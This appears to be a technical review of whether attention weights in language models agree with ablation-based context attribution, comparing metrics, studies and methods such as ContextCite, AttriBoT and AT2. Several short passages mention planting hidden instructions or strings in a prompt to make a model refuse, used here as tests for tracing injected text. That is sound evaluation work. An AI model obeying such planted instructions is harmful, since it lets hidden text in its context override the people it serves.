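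Jain and Wallace measured each word's leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output changes when that word is removed. They ranked the words by this effect and by attention, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 depending on the dataset, and was 0.16 for questions about CNN news articles, the task closest to RAG. Leave-one-out effects generally agreed better with gradients than with attention.

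Attention agreed more closely with leave-one-out effects in simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer, with a correlation about 0.375 higher on average. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM weakened the agreement, since each of its vectors can contain information from every word in the text. Rollout is meant to undo this same mixing.

Jain and Wallace (2019) acknowledged that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower the correlation, and that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words. But such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, and it did not lower it as much. In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called this part of the work convincing and criticized the second premise instead.

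Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. Both changes often had little effect on the output. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". Moving the attention to other words, mainly "was", gave the same prediction.

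The formula for removing a source suggests why shuffling attention weights usually changes predictions little. Moving attention from one word to another changes the output only if their vectors differ, and a BiLSTM can spread the same signal across the vectors of many words. One of the exceptions fits this explanation. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, a few words revealed the diagnosis, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably.

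Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a trained component computes the attention weights, and the other layers learned to work with that component. Inserting arbitrary weights for one text at a time therefore does not show that any trained model would use them. They also argued that an explanation can be meaningful without being the only one possible, because a classifier that reduces a 179-word review to a single number can reach that number in many ways.

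They backed this up with four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets the score for accuracy hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so these tasks did not need attention and could not settle whether it explains anything. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random starting points.** They retrained the same model from eight different starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For short film reviews they varied little. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found such different weights there.
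- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the trained weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes records it scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. The adversaries' weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes records.

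Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures some real information about which words matter, but that nobody should treat it as the only true explanation of a prediction. Their conclusion does not refute the low correlations between attention and leave-one-out effects, which are the part of the dispute most relevant to whether attention can substitute for ablation.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test closer to the derivation above. They set selected weights in a classifier's last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked the output. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But for 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the predicted class.

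Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention until the predicted class changed, and compared the result with removing them in an order based on gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

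Setting a word's attention weight to zero in the last layer does not fully remove the word, because the representations of neighboring words already contain information about it. Of the experiments in the dispute, only Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out comparison removed words from the input.

The models were also very different from those in RAG systems. Most were small classifiers with one or two attention layers and a few possible outputs. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, describes a follow-up that extended the tests to text generation and to the kind of attention that transformers use. Serrano and Smith cautioned that their test would not apply directly to language modeling, where almost any change to the input might change the predicted word.

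## How agreement between the two is scored

Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out effects down the whole ranking. Researchers who work on language models mostly use other measures, and the choice can decide whether attention looks like a good stand-in for ablation. Take an invented prompt with four passages:

| Passage | Leave-one-out effect | Attention score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.30 |
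| B | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.45 |

Removing A makes the answer about 55 times less probable, since e⁴ is about 55. Removing B lowers the answer's probability by about a quarter, and removing C or D has little or no effect. D has the highest attention score, followed by A, C and B.

### Top-k drop

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k sources that a method scores highest and measure how far the log-probability of the original answer R falls:

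top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the k highest-scoring sources)

With k = 1, selecting by attention score removes D and causes a drop of 0.0, while removing A would have caused a drop of 4.0. With k = 2, it removes D and A. If the effects are additive, the drop is now 4.0, compared with 4.3 for the best pair, A and B. Raising k from 1 to 2 therefore raises the drop from 0% to 93% of the maximum.

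A method does well on top-k drop if the right sources are somewhere in its top k. Their order and the rest of the ranking don't affect the score. The drop has no fixed scale because it is summed over the tokens of the answer. A long sentence can lose far more log-probability than an answer that is just a year, and a few large drops may account for most of an average over many answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the drop for each sentence of an answer, with k set to 1, 3 and 5, and then average.

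### Linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether a method's scores predict the effects of arbitrary removals. One draws m random subsets of the sources, as in ContextCite, and records the probability of the original answer with each subset in the prompt. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the sources kept. Then

LDS = ρ(actual probabilities, predicted sums)

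where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over the m subsets.

In the example, attention predicts 0.40 for the subset with only A and B, and 0.60 for the subset with only C and D. But if effects are additive, the answer is about 67 times more probable with A and B than with C and D. Even so, attention has an LDS of 0.55 over all 16 possible subsets, which seems fairly good.

Much of that 0.55 comes from the number of passages kept. Attention scores are never negative, so the predicted sum grows with every passage kept, and in this example adding a passage never lowers the real probability. A method that gave all four passages the same score would get an LDS of 0.76 without any information about which one mattered. This advantage shrinks in longer contexts, and if only one sentence out of 98 matters, equal scores get about 0.1.

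### Correlation between the two rankings

The most direct comparison ranks the sources by leave-one-out effect and by attention, then correlates the ranks. For n sources, with d the difference between a source's two ranks, Spearman's formula (when there are no ties) is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A is first in one ranking and second in the other, B is second and fourth, C is third in both, and D is fourth and first. The squared differences are 1, 4, 0 and 9, which sum to 14, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 14)/60 = −0.4. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Here two pairs agree and four disagree, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 ≈ −0.33. Their leave-one-out measure ignored the direction of the change, so a word whose removal made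 the prediction more confident still counted as important.

These correlations count every position in the ranking, which is a problem when only a few sources matter. Suppose two of 98 sentences strongly affect an answer and the other 96 have effects close to zero. Of the 4,753 pairs of sentences, 4,560 contain neither of the two that matter, and the order within those pairs depends on tiny differences in probability. If attention scores ranked the two important sentences first, in the right order, and the rest at random, the expected tau would be only 0.04.

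Statistical significance doesn't help much in judging agreement, because it depends heavily on the length of the text. Jain and Wallace found a mean tau of about 0.34 for film reviews averaging 19 words, and the correlations were significant in 47% of cases. For CNN articles, which average 761 words, the correlations were about half as large but significant in 95% of cases.

Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It treats each list of scores as an arrow and equals 1 when the two arrows point the same way. For the four passages, it is 0.54. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) applied both kinds of measure to image classifiers, comparing attention weights with another estimate of each feature's importance. For most of 10,000 test images, Kendall's tau was about 0.05 while the cosine similarity was above 0.7. The paper describes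 both as signs of weak agreement, which is reasonable because two lists without negative numbers cannot have a cosine below 0.

### Recovering the outliers

Liu and colleagues avoid the noise from irrelevant sources by checking only whether a method finds the few that matter. They identify these with a statistical test for outliers, which subtracts the mean of all the leave-one-out effects from the largest one and divides by their standard deviation. If the result exceeds a critical value, which depends on the number of sources, the source with that effect is an outlier, and the test repeats the calculation on the remaining sources.

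Among the four passages, A scores 1.50, just above the critical value of 1.48, so it counts as an outlier. With A removed, B scores 1.09, below the new critical value of 1.15, so A is the only outlier.

The next step is to go down the method's own ranking. At each outlier, one computes the precision, which is the share of sources up to that point that are outliers. The mean of these values is the average precision:

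average precision = (1 / number of outliers) × Σ (precision at each outlier's rank)

Attention ranks A second, so the precision at that rank is one in two and the average precision is 0.5. Liu and colleagues then average these scores over all questions in a dataset. This measure suits someone who wants the main sources near the top of a list. It does not account for how large the effects are, it counts an effect just below the critical value as zero, and it is undefined for an answer with no outliers.

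Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that covers the whole ranking but gives the top positions more weight. It compares the two rankings' first items, then their first two, and so on, and averages the overlaps with less weight at each further depth. For A to D, the overlap is zero at depth one, half at depth two and two-thirds at depth three. Trinh and colleagues use this measure for a different comparison, between one method's rankings on two versions of a model.

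### Chance levels and ceilings

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformed method and the best possible method would get. The third column below gives the average result of assigning the same four attention scores to the passages in random order.

| Measure | Attention | Random order | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Top-2 drop | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
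| LDS | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1 |

Attention beats chance on only one measure, the top-2 drop, where it scores close to the maximum. A paper that reported only the top-2 drop would make attention look nearly as good as ablation, while reporting only the rank correlation would make it look worse than chance. Agreement between attention and ablation depends on the measure, so any claim about it has to specify which one it uses.

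Chance levels also change with the number of sources. Random guessing gets an average precision of about 0.5 with one outlier among four passages, but about 0.10 with one among 41 sentences.

The highest possible score is easy to find only for the top-1 drop, where leave-one-out is the best possible method by definition. For larger k, the sources with the largest individual effects may not form the best set, and checking every set of five from 98 sentences would take about 68 million runs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry therefore compare their attention method with what they call "an oracle of sorts", a surrogate fitted separately to each answer from up to 256 ablations. For LDS, the highest possible score is below 1 whenever sources don't combine linearly. If two passages state the same fact and either one is enough, no pair of scores can have an LDS above about 0.82.

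The two measures can also rank real methods differently. Trinh and colleagues tested TokenShapley, which computes scores from the model's internal representations, on questions about Wikipedia articles answered by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Removing TokenShapley's top five sources lowered the log-probability by 140, compared with 120 for ContextCite, but its LDS was 0.56, compared with 0.96 for ContextCite. TokenShapley seems to have found a good set of sources without assigning them scores that accurately predict the effects of other removals.

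The measures also favor methods that work in similar ways, as Trinh and colleagues point out. Top-1 drop is a leave-one-out effect, and LDS uses the same kind of random ablation that ContextCite fits. With the same model on HotpotQA, AttriBoT's approximation of leave-one-out had a larger top-1 drop than ContextCite (92 against 45), while ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS (0.87 against 0.85). Averaged attention has no such advantage on either measure, but a method trained on ablations does.

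### The size of a source

Liu and colleagues' HotpotQA prompts average about 1,250 tokens, 41 sentences and 10 paragraphs. Measuring a top-5 drop therefore means removing 0.4% of the text if the sources are tokens, 12% if they are sentences and half if they are paragraphs. Finding five tokens that matter is a much harder test than finding five paragraphs, so results for sources of different sizes aren't comparable. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry report results for tokens and sentences separately.

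Leave-one-out effects carry over fairly well from sentences to paragraphs. Liu and colleagues added up the effects of removing each sentence in a paragraph individually, and found that the totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the effects of removing whole paragraphs.

Averaged attention favors long passages because it adds up the weights on all of a passage's tokens. *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a method for tracing malicious text in a prompt, describes a baseline that divides by the number of tokens. Suppose A has 30 tokens, B 40, C 50 and D 90. Dividing by length puts A first, with 0.010 per token against 0.005 for D. The same attention weights then give a top-1 drop of 4.0 instead of 0.0, an average precision of 1 instead of 0.5, and a rank correlation of 0.2 instead of −0.4.

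The result also depends on how much of the answer one scores. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect which numbers in an answer came from memory by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.79 on average when they measured at the number itself and 0.67 over the whole sentence.

### Human labels and planted passages

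Papers often report two other measures beside these, and both replace the ablation effect with a different standard of correctness.

One measure is agreement with human evidence labels. Suppose annotators mark D as the passage that supports the answer, perhaps because it states the fact most clearly. Attention ranks D first, so its average precision against the labels is 1.0. Leave-one-out ranks D last and gets 0.25. Leave-one-out does better on top-1 drop, scoring 4.0 to attention's 0.0. These results are consistent because the labels reflect which passage supports the answer, while top-1 drop measures how much a passage influences the model's output.

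Liu and colleagues scored their methods on HotpotQA against human labels and against a large model's leave-one-out effects. Their shortcuts, which include using a small model in place of the large one, agreed more closely with the human labels. With a 300-fold speed-up, average precision against the labels was only 10% lower than for exact leave-one-out. A small model can apparently find the evidence a person would mark while missing some of what the large model relied on.

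For the other measure, the experimenter plants a passage meant to change the answer, such as a hidden instruction, and counts how often the method ranks it first. The experimenter knows in advance, without any ablation, which passage should rank first. But a planted passage that works usually has a very large effect, as passage A does, so the test shows little about how a method ranks ordinary passages with moderate effects.

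The planted text may also not be the cause of the model's response. In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a string of characters in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make a small model refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. This counts as an error if the planted text is assumed to be the cause. However, the model also refused to summarize the article without the planted string, so the sentence about the protester was probably the real cause.

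## Averaged attention against ablation in question answering and summarization

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other methods, including averaged attention. They used three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each. TyDi QA pairs each question with a whole Wikipedia article. HotpotQA pairs each question with several short documents, most of them irrelevant. CNN DailyMail consists of news articles, which the models had to summarize in up to three sentences. The responses came from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

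The researchers treated each sentence as a source and computed the top-k drop (for one, three and five sentences) and the LDS for each method. Besides averaged attention, they tested leave-one-out effects, gradients, and each source's similarity in meaning to the response. They fitted the ContextCite surrogate on 32, 64, 128 or 256 random ablations.

On Llama-3-8B, removing the sentences with the most averaged attention lowered the probability of the response almost as much as removing the sentences picked by the ablation-based surrogate. On Phi-3-mini, averaged attention did poorly. The paper shows these results in bar charts without printed values, which make the order of the methods clear but not the size of the gaps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that attention is not consistently reliable for context attribution.

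With only 32 ablations, the surrogate matched or beat every other method, including leave-one-out, which takes about 167 runs for an average TyDi QA article. With k = 1, the surrogate could at best match leave-one-out. Two ablation methods can therefore pick different sets of three or five sentences, so even a perfect attention score could not agree with both.

In an appendix, the researchers added the model Mistral-7B, attention rollout, and MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing search queries with text from web pages. The surrogate beat both attention scores throughout, and rollout did worse than plain averaging. Rollout had agreed with ablation far better than the final layer's attention did in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, but it showed no such advantage in full-sized language models. One possible reason is that rollout is biased toward the start of the prompt, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues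 describe no correction for this.

They also ran a smaller comparison on Llama-3-70B, with 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, 32 ablations and fewer competing methods. The surrogate again outperformed all of those methods.

### Question answering and summarization

Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw one conclusion for each model and do not single out any dataset. Averaged attention came close to the surrogate on Llama-3-8B but performed poorly on Phi-3-mini, in both summarization and question answering. The model therefore seems to have mattered more than the task.

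The datasets differ in difficulty, however. The last column below gives the chance of picking a particular sentence at random from a context of average length.

| Dataset | Task | Average sentences | Most sentences | Chance of a random hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Questions about one Wikipedia article | 166 | 872 | 0.6% |
| HotpotQA | Questions across several short documents | 42 | 94 | 2.4% |
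| MS MARCO | Search queries about a web page | 36 | 95 | 2.8% |
| CNN DailyMail | Summaries of a news article | 32 | 172 | 3.1% |

A summary also tends to depend on more sentences than an answer does. The published version of the paper counts the sentences whose removal at least halved or doubled a statement's probability, and reports a 95th percentile of 11 for news summaries and 6 for Wikipedia-based answers to Google queries. A summary sentence can depend on as much as a third of an average article, while an answer rarely depends on more than about 6% of an average Wikipedia page, which has 103 sentences.

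This makes a respectable top-1 drop easier to achieve in summarization, because a sentence picked at random is more likely to matter. But if 11 sentences share the effect, removing the best five still leaves six in place, and a high LDS is harder to achieve because it requires sensible scores for all 11. Averaged attention's near match on Llama-3-8B is most impressive for TyDi QA, where it had to find a few sentences among 166.

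Effect sizes vary widely among the examples in the ContextCite appendix. For a summary that began with the arrest of a gambling firm's director, the article's highest-scoring sentence had a surrogate weight of 34.3. For a TyDi QA answer stating that the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, the highest weight was 0.04. Removing any sentence of that article would have made almost no difference, probably because Llama-3-8B could give the answer without it. Every method has a top-k drop near zero in such a case, so the example can't be used to test whether the right sentences received the most attention. A dataset's average drop therefore depends mostly on the answers that do rely on the context.

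The article about the gambling firm also repeats a fact, reporting in two sentences that a director of the firm had been arrested over a £21 million fraud. If news articles often repeat facts this way, single-sentence ablations will understate how much a summary depends on a repeated fact, and a high attention score for a sentence containing it may be mistaken for an error.

The evidence on summarization is limited to one dataset, in which the context is a single article rather than a set of retrieved passages. Liu and colleagues tested only question answering, though they expect their results to carry over to other tasks because many can be phrased as questions about a text.

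### Models with 70 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues tested how well less compute-intensive scores recover the sources with outlying leave-one-out effects. They used about 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers in language processing. From SQuAD 2.0 they took questions that its Wikipedia articles can answer, and they cut each article to ten paragraphs, or about 50 sentences. For QASPER, the sources were paragraphs, about 38 per paper, and prompts averaged about 4,100 tokens.

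Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B generated the answers. The attention score was a sum over all heads and layers, which ranks the sources in the same order as an average would.

They then plotted each method's average precision against the GPU time it took. AttriBoT, their set of shortcuts for ablation, has many settings that trade accuracy for speed. On Llama, no competing method offered a better trade-off on any of the three datasets. In each case, some AttriBoT setting recovered the outliers at least as well as attention did and took no more GPU time.

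Attention's mean average precision on HotpotQA was about 10 points higher on Qwen than on Llama, and on Qwen AttriBoT no longer had the better trade-off. The difference is large, about what random guessing would score on contexts of this length with a single outlier. Liu and colleagues call the Qwen result surprisingly good but don't explain it.

Attention itself, or its relation to the ablation effects, seems to differ between Llama and Qwen. The test is unlikely to have simply been easier on Qwen, because AttriBoT's results were nearly identical for the two models. If removing a sentence from Qwen's prompt produced more outliers, for instance, every method's precision would tend to rise.

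### Comparisons from 2026

Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini date from the spring of 2024, and the two larger models from later that year. All four are several generations behind current models, so the results above are best read as describing only these older models.

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models that accept text, images, audio and video. In its document task, which is close to RAG, the model wrote a long answer to each of 400 questions, given 15 quotes from a long document, about ten of them text passages and five images. The researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the layers. They then hid the two quotes with the highest scores, replacing them with blank tokens or a black image of the same length, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell per token. They defined lift as this fall minus the average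 fall from hiding two random quotes, so a score no better than chance has a lift of 0.

| Method | Model | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.389 |
| Leave-one-out | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.368 |
| Averaged attention, late layers | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.351 |
| Similarity in meaning | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.216 |
| Averaged attention, late layers | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.316 |
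| Averaged attention, late layers | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.105 |
| Attention with trained head weights | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.432 |

A lift of 0.351 means that hiding the top two quotes made each token of the answer about 1.4 times less probable, on average, than hiding two random ones. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, averaged attention reached 95% of the leave-one-out figure. Attention and leave-one-out differed by 0.017, slightly less than the difference of 0.021 between the two ablation methods. Attention was practically as good as ablation for choosing two quotes out of 15 on this model.

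On MiniCPM-o 4.5, the same recipe produced only about a quarter of the lift that trained head weights did. Yan and colleagues chose their settings on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which may have favored that model, for example if the informative heads in MiniCPM-o are in earlier layers. Their trained version draws on all layers, so its advantage comes from both better layers and better heads. Lifts for different models also aren't directly comparable, because one model's answers may depend more on the quotes than another's. Even so, the variation between models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found in 2024 also appears in newer models.

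Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a much weaker relation between attention and ablation. Most of their results come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed each sentence of the prompt in turn and recorded the change in the log-odds, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Across pairs of open models, averaged attention explained a median of 0.5% of the variation in these changes, and at most 4.2%. Rollout explained a median of 0.3%, and at most 6.3%. Attention did almost as badly on three other sets of tasks, which covered logical inference, pronoun resolution and multiple-choice reading comprehension.

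Three features of the design lower these numbers. One is that the effects have a sign. Suppose a passage has four sentences, of which one supports "yes", one supports "no", and two don't matter. Removing them changes the log-odds by 2, −2, 0 and 0, and their attention scores are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The two sentences that matter have the highest attention scores, but the correlation between attention and the signed effects is zero. If the signs were dropped, the correlation would be 1.

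The comparison is also between one model's attention and a different model's ablation effects, so it mixes disagreement between attention and ablation with disagreement between the models. The researchers also pooled the segments of all prompts, including the instructions and the question. The choice of segments made a large difference for another internal measure, how far removing a segment shifts the model's final representation. This measure accounted for 10.8% of the variation in the size of another model's effects across all segments, but 42.5% across passage sentences alone.

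The near-zero figures therefore show that averaged attention gives almost no information about whether a sentence pushed the answer toward "yes" or "no", and that it can't be used to compare effect sizes between prompts. They don't show that attention ranks the passages within a prompt badly.

### Why the model matters

The ContextCite and AttriBoT experiments both include HotpotQA. On that dataset, averaged attention was close to ablation on Llama-3-8B, poor on Phi-3-mini, and about 10 points better on Qwen 2.5 72B than on Llama 3.1 70B, so the dataset can't explain these differences.

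The best-tested explanation is that weighting all heads equally obscures the informative ones more in some models than in others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that averaged attention also did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but that a score with learned head weights matched ablation. The MiniCPM-o result shows the same pattern. Attention in both models therefore contains information about which sources matter, but averaging loses it. Neither study tested why equal weighting worsens the score so much more in Phi and MiniCPM-o than in Llama-3-8B or Qwen.

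Model size doesn't explain the differences in agreement. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B differed by 10 points despite being almost the same size, although the difference between Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini would fit a size explanation. Agreement doesn't rise with answer accuracy either. On the document task, averaged attention worked far better on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which answered 23.8% of the questions fully correctly, than on MiniCPM-o 4.5, which answered 50.5% fully correctly.

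Another possibility is that ablation effects vary between models while attention scores stay much the same. Chlenski and colleagues found some evidence for this in pairs of open models, where one model's averaged attention accounted for a median of 90% of the variation in the other's, compared with 40% for ablation effects. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had attention scores similar to those of larger models, although its predictions and ablation effects were very different. If two models have nearly the same averaged attention but different ablation effects, averaged attention can't match the ablation effects of both.

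Some of that 90% may come from features that have little to do with content, such as a sentence's position in the prompt, so the figure probably overstates how similarly the models process a passage. The explanation also fits the success of trained head weights. Individual heads may differ between models in ways that track the ablation effects, and averaging hundreds of heads could remove most of those differences.

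An untested explanation involves attention sinks. A head's weights must add up to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to it, and many heads put the surplus on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call the sink. *AttnComp* (2025) reports the weight on this token for 16 heads from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, given questions with either retrieved documents or random Wikipedia documents. The weight rose as the documents became less relevant, although it changed little among the retrieved sets.

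A sink at the start of the prompt would help averaged attention. If a head with nothing to contribute gives 0.95 of its weight to the first token, it can add at most 0.05 to the passages, so it hardly affects the average. If another model's heads put their surplus weight on commas or line breaks inside the passages, that weight would count as attention to the passages and could outweigh the attention from useful heads. Phi-3-mini might do this, but that is a guess. The *AttnComp* measurement covered only one model and didn't include ablation effects. Dividing by length might not solve the problem, since *AttnTrace* includes a baseline that does this and calls the baseline's performance suboptimal.

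None of these explanations can be used to predict how well averaged attention will work on a new model, so anyone who wants to use it has to run ablations on a sample of answers and compare the results with the attention scores. With 42 sentences per context, measuring leave-one-out effects for 100 answers takes about 4,300 runs. These runs are needed only once, and they are far fewer than the roughly 64,000 that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry needed to train their head weights.

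### Ablating a smaller model instead

AttriBoT's shortcuts weaken the main argument for attention, which is that it takes little compute. The most effective shortcut is to run the ablations on a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small model then computes the probability of that answer with and without each source.

On HotpotQA, the ablation effects for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those for Llama 3.1 70B, and the correlation was still 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so using the smaller models reduces it by factors of about 9 and 70, respectively.

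Liu and colleagues combine this with other ways to reduce computation. When they remove the thirtieth sentence, the first 29 are unchanged, so they reuse the stored computations for that part of the prompt. This halves the work in theory and made ablation about 1.6 times faster in practice. At the full 300-fold speed-up, attribution took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer.

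Plain leave-one-out on HotpotQA takes about 41 ablated runs of the 70B model. A 300-fold speed-up reduces this to about a seventh of one run. Recomputing attention weights that a fast implementation didn't store can take nearly half a run, judging by the timing Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry reported for an 8-billion-parameter model. Ablating a small model can therefore take less time than reading the large model's attention, unless the system already records the weights while generating the answer. Using attention does avoid keeping a second model in memory.

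The fastest settings are also less accurate. A more careful option is to use the small model only to shortlist sentences, then ablate those sentences with the large model. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten sentences that the 8B model scored highest, these included 85% of the sentences that were outliers for the 70B model.

Agreement with the 70B model fell somewhat when Liu and colleagues replaced a small Llama with Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B, which belong to other model families. A correlation of 0.94 means that the small model's effects account for 88% of the variation in the large model's. Chlenski and colleagues found less agreement between open models on BoolQ, where one model's effects accounted for a median of 40% of the variation in another's. The best pair, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, reached 56%, and shuffled effects gave 17.5%.

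Differences between the two experiments explain some of this gap. Liu and colleagues had two models from the same family score the same written answer, while Chlenski and colleagues compared shifts between "yes" and "no", often across families. A correlation over all sentences depends heavily on the few with very large effects, so 0.94 mainly shows that results for those sentences were similar in the small and large Llama models.

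Chlenski and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Qwen 2.5 14B as a substitute for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sorted the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the most influential sentence for Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a count of shared words. For the remaining questions, the two models agreed only 47% of the time. Qwen's ablation effects therefore partly indicate when it is a reliable substitute, but its confidence in the answer didn't help.

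Attention can't be used for GPT-4o because its attention weights are not public. Ablation is still possible on questions with a few fixed answers, since OpenAI's interface provides the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models because users can't see even those probabilities. For such models, outsiders can only compare the text of new answers or use an open model as a substitute. The substitute's ablation effects are a much better guide than its attention. In the BoolQ tests, an open model's ablation effects accounted for a median of 40% of the variation in a closed model's effects, while its averaged attention accounted for 0.1%.

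## Attention heads weighted to predict ablation effects

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry designed AT2 (Attribution with Attention) because averaging across heads obscures the informative ones. It gives each head a coefficient and uses ablations to find the coefficients that best predict the effect of removing a source.

### One coefficient per head

AT2 computes each head's attention to a source in the same way as averaged attention, then combines the heads unequally:

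score of source s = Σ θ_h × (attention of head h to s)

The sum runs over every head in every layer. Each model has its own coefficients θ_h, which stay the same for every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it has 1,024 coefficients. If they were all equal and positive, AT2 would rank sources exactly as averaged attention does.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry fit the coefficients in four steps:

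1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's own answers, and record every head's attention to every source.
2. For each prompt, mask about half of the sources at random and record the logit of the original answer's probability. Do this 32 times.
3. For each ablation, add up the current scores of the sources that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums correlate more strongly with the logits, then return to step 3.

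The coefficients start out equal, so training begins at averaged attention and moves away from it only where that improves the predictions.

Suppose a model has just two heads, A and B, and the passages about the library affect the logit of "2013" exactly as they did in the earlier surrogate. The table shows how much each head attends to each passage and the results of combining the heads in two ways.

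| Passage | Effect on the logit | Head A | Head B | Plain average | A − 0.1 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.195 |
| Correlation over all 16 subsets | 1 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The plain average ranks the irrelevant passage 3 second and passage 4 last. Training would weight head A heavily and give head B a small negative coefficient, which ranks passages 2 and 4 highest. Negative coefficients also allow a source's score to fall below zero, which averaged attention can't do. In this example, however, the wrong passage gets the negative score.

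Doubling all the scores doesn't change a correlation, so AT2 learns which sources matter more for a given answer, but not how far the log-probability would fall without them. The training also doesn't ensure that a score of 0.2 means the same thing for two different answers.

As derived earlier, removing a source changes a head's output by a × (V_S − V_R). AT2 uses the attention weight a but not the difference in values, so its fixed coefficient for each head has to stand in for that difference. In the earlier two-head example, removing passage 2 changed the first head's output by 0.06 for a weight of 0.6, or 0.1 per unit of attention. Removing passage 4 changed the second head's output by 0.5 for a weight of 0.1, or 5 per unit. With coefficients of 0.1 and 5, the passages score 0.06 and 0.5, which match the true changes, whereas averaged attention ranked the passages in the wrong order.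 The coefficients work on a new prompt only if each head's effect per unit of attention is about the same there. That seems plausible for a head that always copies whatever it attends to, and less so for one whose contribution depends on the text.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes (2,000 × 32), and each new model needs its own coefficients. After training, scoring an answer takes less than half a pass. Fitting a separate surrogate to each answer from 32 ablations also takes 64,000 passes for 2,000 answers, so AT2 takes less computation overall for anyone attributing many more than 2,000 answers.

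### Results on new answers

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets, CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, also appeared in the ContextCite experiments. The fourth, Natural Questions, pairs Google queries with Wikipedia articles. They scored each sentence of an answer separately and measured the top-5 drop and the LDS, once with sentences as sources and once with tokens.

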